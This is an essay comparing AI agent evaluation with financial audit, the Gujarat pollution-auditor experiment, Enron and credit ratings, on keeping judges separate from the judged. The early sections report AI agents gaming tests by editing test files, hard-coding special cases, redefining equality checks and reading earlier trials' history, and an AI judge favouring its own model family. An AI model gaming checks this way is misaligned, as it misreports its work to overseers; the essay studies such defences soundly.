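# Separating the Evaluator from the Evaluated: AI Agent Testing Compared with Financial Audit, Peer Review and Inspection

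## What is kept apart when work is judged, and why

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. The companies that build agents, the customers who buy them and the governments that regulate them mostly learn how well an agent works by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Auditors who check company accounts, referees who read papers for scientific journals and inspectors who test cars have done comparable work for much longer. In all of these fields, the people or companies being judged may have some influence over how the judging is done.

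Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a calendar program that treats every fourth year as a leap year, even 1900 and 2100, which are not. A test file in the same folder compares the program's answers for a few years, including 1900, with the correct ones. The agent gets credit if every test passes, so it can earn the same score by writing the calendar rule correctly, by changing the expected answer for 1900 in the test file, or by adding an exception to the program for 1900 that leaves 2100 wrong.

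Agents do sometimes cheat in this way, raising a score by exploiting the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task as intended. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often they did so on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, for instance by requiring a wrong answer for one input. An agent could pass such a task only by cheating. The agents could read and edit the tests but were told not to modify them. With one altered answer per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of those adapted from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter, self-contained problems. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8%.

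Those tasks leave an agent no honest way to succeed, and cheating seems less common in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) covers 504 steps of work by four coding agents and reports no case in which an agent's version of a project passed its own tests but failed the original ones. That comparison would expose a rewritten test but not a special case written for 1900, because code with that special case also passes the original tests.

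### How an evaluation of an agent runs

The producer is the party whose work is judged, and the evaluator is the person, organisation or program that judges it. The calendar example has two producers with different powers. The agent can edit a file, while the company that built the agent can decide which tests to take and which results to publish.

The criteria are the rules the work must meet, here the rule for leap years. Hidden data are the expected answers, unreleased test cases or sampling choices that the producer must not see, here the years in the test file. The term "hidden data" comes from *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), which separates running a coding agent's tests from judging the results. A producer has to know the criteria, or it will fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,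 therefore recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. If the producer also knows the hidden data, it may get only the years in the test file right.

An evaluation starts with a task, which consists of instructions and a definition of success. Software that Anthropic calls the evaluation harness gives the agent a workspace with files and tools. The agent reads, runs commands, checks the results and makes changes until it stops. The harness records every step in a transcript. A grader then scores the transcript or the outcome, which is the final state of the workspace. These can differ. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Some graders are programs that run tests. Others are people or AI judges, which are models that grade the output of another model or agent.

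The same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators run several trials and combine the results. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials will pass all three of three trials about 42% of the time (0.75³), and at least one of three about 98% of the time. Whoever chooses the rule for combining trials therefore has considerable influence over the score.

### Five separations

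Preventing people from approving their own work is an old idea, which accountants call separation of duties. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, traces it from accounting and financial workflow into computer security, where it is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's control catalogue. Writers on AI evaluation have not agreed on a name. Houlamy and colleagues write of "privilege separation", while *SkillAlchemy* (2026), on methods for writing instruction packages that agents can load, has an "Evaluation Isolation Protocol" to keep test inputs and scoring programs out of the writing stage.

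"Method isolation" has no settled definition either. Here it means preventing the producer from reading, altering or influencing how the evaluator judges its work, and preventing the evaluator's view of who made the work, or how, from affecting the verdict. This definition covers five separations.

| Separation | What it requires | The failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The evaluator's pay, appointment and career do not depend on the producer | The evaluator passes bad work to keep a client or a job |
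| Knowledge | The producer does not know the hidden data, or when and where a check will come | The producer gets right only what the check covers |
| Control | The producer cannot change the tests, the records or the verdict | The producer rewrites a test or a result |
| Blinding | The evaluator does not know who made the work or how | A famous name earns marks that the work does not |
| Faults | The evaluator does not share the components or habits that would make it miss what the producer missed | Both make the same mistake and neither notices |

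An evaluation can have one of these separations without the others. Zhong and colleagues tried three arrangements on their impossible SWE-bench tasks. In the first, agents could read and edit the tests. In the second, they could only read them, so they had no control over the tests but still knew what was in them. This worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by rewriting tests. But an agent could still write exceptions for the test inputs, or redefine "equals" so that every comparison came out true. In the third, agents could not see the tests, and successful cheating fell to nearly zero. The agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because a visible test is a useful guide.

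In Ghosh's results, every cheat by the Claude models was a special case written to fit the visible tests, and none left an edited test behind. Locking the test file would have stopped none of them, because the models could cheat by knowing the tests without controlling them.

Answers can also leak when the agent has no access to the answer file. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier trials, which was still in the workspace. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from experience, guards against several such leaks. The agent cannot see the grading rubric, and each grading request starts a fresh container (a sealed-off software environment) that the agent cannot enter. These measures separate knowledge and control between the agent and the grader. But the grader is also an AI agent,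 and isolating it cannot remove any blind spots the two models share.

Some evidence suggests that a model judges work differently when it comes from a related model. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade physics research by AI agents. It reached the same pass-or-fail decision as the original reviewer on almost all the work of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but was more lenient with models of its own family. This leniency need not come from shared faults. It could come from a preference for a familiar style, which blinding might not remove either if the style reveals the author.

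Newer AI benchmarks borrow from older practice in limiting what evaluators know and what they stand to gain. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents inside a simulated company, paid its experts a fixed rate that did not depend on how the models performed. While refining the criteria, the experts read outputs without knowing which model had written them. *Explain Your Code* (2026) takes a related precaution with AI judges that examine students. One judge sees only a student's program and another sees only the oral exam, to keep tidy code from raising the oral mark and a fluent defence from raising the code mark. The separation is incomplete, because the judge of the oral exam also receives the other judge's assessment of how machine-made the code looks.

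The word "independent" usually means only that the evaluator's interests are separate from those of the party being evaluated, and often the separation is slight. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit schemes in *Outsider Oversight*, covering fields from children's toys to nursing homes, mainly in the United States. In six of the ten schemes they class as third-party audits, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. They conclude that if the audited party also sets the scope and the access, and little happens after the audit, the result may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company checking itself.

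### Finding a fault and reporting it

Why one separation cannot stand in for another is easiest to see in a definition from accounting. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, treated the quality of an audit as a joint probability. The auditor must, in the words that Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote from her, "discover a breach in the client's accounting system", and must then report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. Written out:

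quality = (chance of finding a fault) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

An auditor who finds 80% of serious faults and reports half of those has a quality score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so 40 of every 100 serious faults come to light. Perfect tests would raise the score only to 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, because the auditor would still report only half of what the tests found. Restoring the auditor's independence while keeping the old tests would raise it to 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. Weak tests also limit quality. An evaluator who reports every fault found, but whose tests find only one in five, scores 0.2, which is worse than the compromised auditor's original score.

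DeAngelo's "market assessed" probability is strictly what outsiders believe about the auditor, since they cannot watch the audit. To explain the second factor, she assumed in a companion paper of the same year that auditors learn a client's books over time, so they bid low for the first year and earn the money back later. A client can therefore put pressure on an auditor by threatening to leave. But an auditor that gave in would lose business with its other clients if the truth came out, and she inferred that large audit firms, with more to lose, would be more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated such a learning curve, and that the link between an auditor's size and its chance of finding a fault was vague. These objections apply to the claim about size but not to the product of the two factors, which is only a definition.

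Some evidence suggests that the two factors multiply in practice. Prawitt, Smith and Wood had earlier added features of competence and independence into one score and found only mixed signs that it went with better financial reporting. In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) measured the two separately, using survey answers from 189 heads of internal audit at large American companies. They found that each went with better reporting only when the other was also present. The study is correlational, uses the average hourly cost of audit staff as a rough measure of competence, and covers only auditors inside the company. Still, the result fits a product better than a sum, in which more skill could make up for less independence.

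For AI agents, the first factor is the chance that the grading catches a bad solution. That chance falls when the agent knows the hidden data or when an AI judge shares the agent's blind spots. The second factor is the chance that a failing verdict reaches the people who rely on it. A test program has no client to lose, but an agent may overwrite the program's result, or the company may leave that result out of its announcement. Both chances can fall together, because an evaluator who does not intend to report a fault has little reason to look hard for one.

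The product counts only faults that slip through, but a weak test can also mark correct work as wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published scientific results. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive software around the model, the score rose to 95%. Because both things changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. But an independent evaluator using the same faulty grader would have got the same wrong score.

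### Why a measure degrades once rewards hang on it

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a regularity found in past statistics is likely to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity may be genuine and still depend on the institutions of its time. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe several ways this breakdown happens, one of which requires no bad faith. With any inexact measure, a score is true ability plus noise, so choosing the highest scorers partly selects for luck, and their ability will on average fall short of their scores. The problem is worse when the party being measured has its own aims, knows the measure and tries to influence it directly.

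In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides attention among several tasks. In the main version, the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given, so paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those others are to measure, the weaker the reward an employer should attach to the measurable one. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even where good measures of output exist. Their main illustration is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

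Method isolation solves only part of this problem, and the rest requires better criteria. Keeping the answers from the Greenville teacher would have stopped her from passing them on, but it would not have stopped a colleague from honestly drilling the tested skills and dropping everything else. Similarly, hiding the years in the test file keeps an agent from passing by adding an exception for 1900, but a company that trains its agent to pass tests may still end up with code that no human can maintain if no test measures maintainability.

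So a separation that helped in one field may be useless in another. Anyone copying it for AI agents first needs to know what it kept apart, what evidence shows that this helped, and whether the cause of the benefit exists for agents. The last question is easy to overlook. An inspector who depends on fees from the firms under inspection has a reason to be lenient, which goes away if the money comes from somewhere else. A test program earns no fee, so changing who pays will not make it stricter. But the company that commissions the test and advertises the score stands to gain from a lenient result, and the people it hires to do the judging may have the same reason to be lenient as the inspector.

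## The Gujarat experiment on who pays pollution auditors

Until 2015, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The state's High Court had set up these audits in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing the legal limits. Each year a plant hired a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons to sample air and waste water. The firm then sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

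As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have technical degrees, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the Board strike off auditors for false reports. Yet plants, auditors and the Board all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking and analysing the required samples cost roughly 40,000 at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples.

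In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the Board's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 kept the old system.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the reform plants and paid them from a central pool raised for the study. In the first year, the fee was 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges that never audited plants of this class then visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next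 quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Random assignment and the pooled fee separated the auditor's interest from the plant's. The colleges also repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and auditors could not tell which readings would be checked. But both groups scheduled visits in advance, so a plant knew when the auditor was coming and could run its pollution filters for the day.

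### How the researchers knew which reports were false

Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particles in boiler smoke were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. This pattern was suspicious, but it did not prove that anyone was lying. Cleaning smoke costs money, so plants might have been cleaning just enough to comply, or the authorities might have set the limit at a level most plants could just meet.

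To find out, the researchers also needed independent readings from plants under the old system, so near the end of the second year they sent the colleges to a sample of plants in both groups. They had not warned auditors that this could happen at old-system plants, and they did not pass the results to the Board. Only 19% of the repeat readings at those plants were just under the limit. 59% were above it, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. If plants had been aiming for the limit, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. The colleges also found very clean smoke more often than the auditors had reported it, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring.

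Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat readings at old-system plants were within the limits, but in the auditors' reports the share was 29 percentage points higher. Under the reform this gap fell by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued, and auditors' readings for smoke particles still clustered under the limit more than the repeat readings did.

A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so one mismatched pair of readings would have meant little. Over hundreds of pairs, differences caused by daily variation should roughly cancel out, but these differences leaned heavily towards compliance.

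Auditors volunteered for the reform, so it might have attracted honest ones. To account for this, the researchers looked at firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reform plant than at a plant outside the reform.

### What happened to the pollution

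About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reform plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the experiment, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. But in the original paper, the fall came mostly from waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

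The average also depends on a few old-system plants with extreme readings. Capping readings at the 99th percentile reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because these plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, which fits the way the Board punished violations. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, because the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

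### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

The experiment tested several reforms together, so it does not isolate the effect of changing who pays the auditor. Every plant in the reform group had a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a common pool and whose readings were subject to repeat measurement. Payment also changed in two ways, because the money came from a new source and the average fee nearly doubled.

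The researchers doubted that the parts would work alone. Their reasons are plausible, but the sample was too small to test each part separately. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even if the fee came from a pool. Without repeat measurement, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, it would not cover the cost of sampling.

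The evidence about two parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at reform plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy bonuses began. The bonuses are the likely cause, although anything else that changed only for reform plants at that time could also explain the jump. The other evidence comes from the checks at the end of the second year. Audit firms that had recently had a client's readings checked became more accurate at old-system plants, which still chose and paid them. The researchers call this evidence tentative. If it holds, checking an evaluator's work can help even when the evaluator's conflict of interest remains.

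### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, also had to approve any change and did not do so until 2015. Software then began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state, for a fixed fee. According to J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required auditors' work to be double-checked.

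The on-site rechecking had still not begun in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, one of the study's funders. Officials were reading through the audit reports instead. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The Board did plan to use random assignment again for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020).

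Gujarat therefore kept the separation of interest but dropped the measurements that would show whether it was still working. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019. In *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 review of air pollution control in the state, it noted that the reports' figures for chimney emissions did not match the Board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. This mismatch is not evidence that auditors had gone back to helping their clients, because the office did not say which figures were wrong or in which direction, and its sample included refineries and power stations, which are very different from small textile mills.

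India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), also require auditors to be assigned to projects at random, but leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits commissioned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire these auditors to check their own compliance, so the old practice of firms hiring their own auditors may partly continue.

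### Factories and vehicle test stations

Two larger studies suggest that the problem extends beyond Gujarat, though neither assigned auditors at random. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Big brands require these audits of the factories that make their goods. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

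The result for returning auditors suggests that changing who pays auditors would not remove all their ties to the factories. Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors may grow friendly with managers, or keep looking at the problems they already know about. In DeAngelo's terms, friendship makes auditors less likely to report a fault, and habit makes them less likely to find it. But the result is based on counts of reported violations, which may also fall on a second visit because the factory fixed some after the first. Gujarat's repeat measurements could distinguish these explanations.

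In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Stations with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The important difference here was how easily customers could go elsewhere. Areas with many stations may differ in other ways, such as the age of their cars, but losing customers whose cars fail gives stations an obvious motive to be lenient.

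Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when rules restrict price competition, since a station that cannot offer a cheaper test can still offer an easier one. This matters for anyone copying Gujarat's fixed fee, which might have made auditors compete harder on leniency if the plants had kept the right to choose their auditors.

### A pooled fund for AI evaluators

AI companies also commission evaluations of their own models, often from small organisations that need the work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. As a warning about companies choosing and paying their own assessors, it cites Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron.

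Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, could provide the initial funding. Assessors would have to meet eligibility rules, would rotate away from a company after a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

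As in Gujarat, an assessor would have less to gain from a lenient report, because contributions depend on spending and a bad verdict would not reduce the assessor's fee. Rotating assessors would do less on its own. Gujarat's old rules already limited an audit firm to three years with the same plant, but the plant also chose the next firm.

Companies could leave a voluntary fund, a weakness the Gujarat pool did not have. If one company paid $50 million and four others paid $10 million each, the largest contributor would supply more than half of the money, and the fund's managers might hesitate to send it a strict assessor. In Gujarat, the law required the audits and allowed the Board to close a plant that filed none. Even so, around 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, and the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were staying away. AI companies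 with the worst results would have a similar reason to stay out of a voluntary fund.

Yearly random assignment may also work poorly for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as in auditing company accounts. An assessor who needs secure access to a new model and its internal tools faces a similar delay. Longer assignments would reduce how often this happens, but they risk the familiarity that seems to make factory auditors more lenient.

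### Rechecking the evaluator when there is nothing to measure

A pooled fund would give assessors less reason to be lenient, but it would not show whether they had become accurate. Koivula and Tlaie also call for other checks, including the four-eyes principle, under which a second person reviews the work. In Gujarat, a second team could measure pollution in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators often have no comparable quantity to measure. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit programmes they surveyed in other fields had specific standards for what to check, and warned that standards for algorithm audits may be unclear.

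Some AI results can be checked in much the same way. If an evaluator reports that an agent passed 75 of 100 programming tasks, a second team can run the same version of the agent on the same tasks. A rerun would expose an invented score, but a small difference would not prove dishonesty. If the agent has a 75% chance of passing each task, two honest runs will often differ by several points, and about one pair in twenty will differ by roughly 12 or more. As with the pollution readings, the checker would need to compare many results to see whether the evaluator's errors favour the company being tested.

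Repeating the run would also repeat any grading mistake, such as the CORE-Bench grader rejecting correct answers. The second team therefore needs to regrade a random sample of the agent's work by another method, such as having a human expert read it carefully.

Planted faults could also be used to test evaluators. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need this in Gujarat, because pollution varies unpredictably on its own. For AI, a fund could add transcripts with known cheating to an evaluator's workload, or supply a model with a deliberate flaw. If the evaluator reports 8 of 20 planted faults, DeAngelo's combined probability of finding a fault and reporting it is roughly 0.4. This estimate covers only the kinds of faults that somebody thought to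 plant, and a careful evaluator may recognise them and treat them differently.

Neither method works well for a judgment such as whether a model is safe to release. A second panel can give its opinion, but no instrument can settle a disagreement between the panels, and they may share a mistake if they agree. It would also be harder to detect the pattern that first drew attention in Gujarat, an unusual number of results just on the acceptable side of a threshold. The Gujarat study had more than 13,000 readings from audit reports, while a leading AI company releases only a handful of major models a year.

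## Enron and the independence rules for company auditors

Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, much as Gujarat's factories once paid their pollution auditors. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules and present the company's finances fairly, and investors who cannot see the books rely on that opinion. The best-known failure of this arrangement involved Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. For the year 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

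Much of the false accounting concerned partnerships that Enron's own executives ran. At the time, a company could leave another entity's debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled that entity and kept an investment worth at least 3% of its assets at risk in it. Some of Enron's partnerships failed even this test. Enron had to cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, or 19%, according to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board.

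### Checking one's own advice and keeping the client

Andersen had helped to design the accounting that it later audited. Powers and colleagues found that Enron settled the accounting for almost all the partnership deals with "extensive participation and structuring advice from Andersen". The firm billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals, on top of its audit fee. Advising on the accounting lowers both of DeAngelo's factors. The auditor is less likely to find a mistake, because it starts from the same reading of the rules that produced the mistake, and less likely to report one, because it would have to admit that its own advice was wrong.

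Andersen also stood to lose a very large client. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep Enron. They estimated that fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that they could manage the risks, according to Fox News (2015). An internal email from that month suggests that Andersen had concerns about how Enron was disclosing the partnerships. A week later, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure and would approve the accounts, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. A ban on consulting would have removed the first problem, but Andersen would still have had a large client to lose, since the audit alone brought in $25 million.

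DeAngelo had expected large firms to resist such pressure because they have more to lose. Enron's $52 million was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but Andersen may have failed to resist because the partners in charge of the account depended on Enron much more than the firm did. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 over its handling of the Enron audit, and it gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, the firm's damaged reputation kept it from recovering.

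Andersen's spokesman called the board's report self-serving, and the firm's chief executive had told Congress that Enron withheld vital information about one of the partnerships. If that is true, part of the failure was a lack of access to information, which no independence rule would have fixed. Powers and colleagues had seen only some of Andersen's working papers, so their report cannot settle the matter.

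### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002). To keep auditors from checking their own work, the act bars them from selling certain services to a company while auditing it. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and running the company's internal audit, which Andersen had done for Enron. Auditors can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves.

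The ban does not clearly cover the kind of advice Andersen gave about the partnerships, because auditors routinely discuss with clients how to record transactions. A separate rule requires the auditor to tell the audit committee which alternative treatments it discussed with managers and which one it preferred.

Partner rotation limits how familiar an auditor becomes with a client. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years in a row, so somebody new looks at the earlier judgments. But the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. Rather than require companies to change firms, Congress asked its own audit office to study the idea. In 2003 that office concluded that the cost and the loss of knowledge about the client probably made it an inefficient remedy.

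Auditors may also go easy on a client because they hope to work there. Under the cooling-off rule, a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the year before the new audit begins. The rule also makes it harder for a company to exploit a recent auditor's knowledge of how the firm decides what to check. One year is short, however. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had left Andersen about a decade before the collapse.

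Managers often had a lot of influence over hiring and paying the auditor who checked their figures. Congress gave these decisions to the audit committee, a group of directors who may not take any fees from the company beyond their board pay. The committee must also give employees a way to complain anonymously. This separation is within the company, since the committee members sit on its board and it still pays the auditor. Enron also had an audit committee, and Andersen told it that the company's disclosures were adequate.

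The accounting profession largely policed itself, with firms reviewing one another's work, until Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and those with fewer than 100 listed clients at least every three years. Listed companies fund it roughly in proportion to their market value, whatever the inspectors find. The arrangement resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but this funding covers only the inspection of auditors, and each company still pays its own auditor.

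### Whether consulting fees make auditors lenient

Many studies of auditor independence count going-concern opinions, an auditor's formal warnings that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders, so an auditor who depends on a client should give fewer of them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the warnings and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. They suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the gain from pleasing a client. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also reports no link with consulting fees among manufacturers in financial trouble, but those that paid more for the audit itself were more likely to receive a warning.

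Other results are less reassuring. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found that around 2002 higher consulting fees went with fewer warnings and more restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange also found fewer warnings in Australia when consulting fees were higher. Fewer warnings need not mean worse audits, because an auditor who learns about a company through consulting may raise fewer false alarms, but it is harder to explain the restatements this way.

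Companies that disclosed more consulting by their auditors in early 2001 were also more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. This resembles Gujarat's smoke readings just under the legal limit, but the same companies were not more likely to meet other profit targets.

*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that the studies that found no effect used measures too weak to detect one. Suppose independent auditors would issue warnings for 50% of distressed companies, and slightly compromised auditors would do so for 45%. With 200 companies in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Current fees may also be the wrong thing to measure. Raji and colleagues cite Causholli and others (2014), who found lower-quality audits where clients had signalled that they would buy consulting in future.

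So consulting fees do not seem to compromise most audits. They may still contribute to a few disastrous audit failures, which would barely affect the averages in these studies. That possibility is a reasonable argument for the ban, although the evidence on fees neither confirms nor refutes it.

### Credit ratings before and after a change of payer

Most of this research compares different companies, and those that buy a lot of consulting may differ in other ways. Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison. A rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. By the early 1970s, Moody's was charging the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. In 1974, S&P began charging issuers too.

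In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and the gap closed. A change in the economy does not easily explain this, because it should have moved both agencies' ratings. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where it probably had the most reason to please the issuer.

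This comparison is better evidence that payment matters than most of the work on consulting fees. By itself, it does not show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before 1974. An issuer that pays can also decline to buy a rating, so who paid and who chose changed together, as they did in Gujarat.

### Rotation and expertise

The evidence on rotating lead audit partners is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found few benefits, except that restatements increased in the first two years after a change. The increase is probably a good sign, because a new partner may be finding errors that the previous one missed or accepted. Raji and colleagues also cite research that found credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

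But an auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. According to studies of food safety inspectors, frequent contact with a plant may improve an inspector's expertise but also give the plant more opportunities to pressure or bribe the inspector. Rotating the audit partner while keeping the firm is a compromise. The new partner can use the firm's files and ask colleagues about the client, but may also adopt their assumptions.

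### Reading the PCAOB's deficiency rates

The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and publishes the share with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rate probably overstates how common deficiencies are among all audits.

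The latest results appeared in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
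| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their combined rate had earlier risen, from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Neither the rise nor the fall has a single obvious meaning, because DeAngelo's two factors apply to inspectors as well:

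published rate = (share of audits with a deficiency) × (chance that inspectors find it) × (chance that the finding reaches the published report)

Suppose 40% of the inspected audits are deficient, and inspectors find half of those and publish every finding. The published deficiency rate is then 20%. It would fall to 8% if only 16% of the audits were deficient, or if 40% were still deficient but 60% of the findings were not published.

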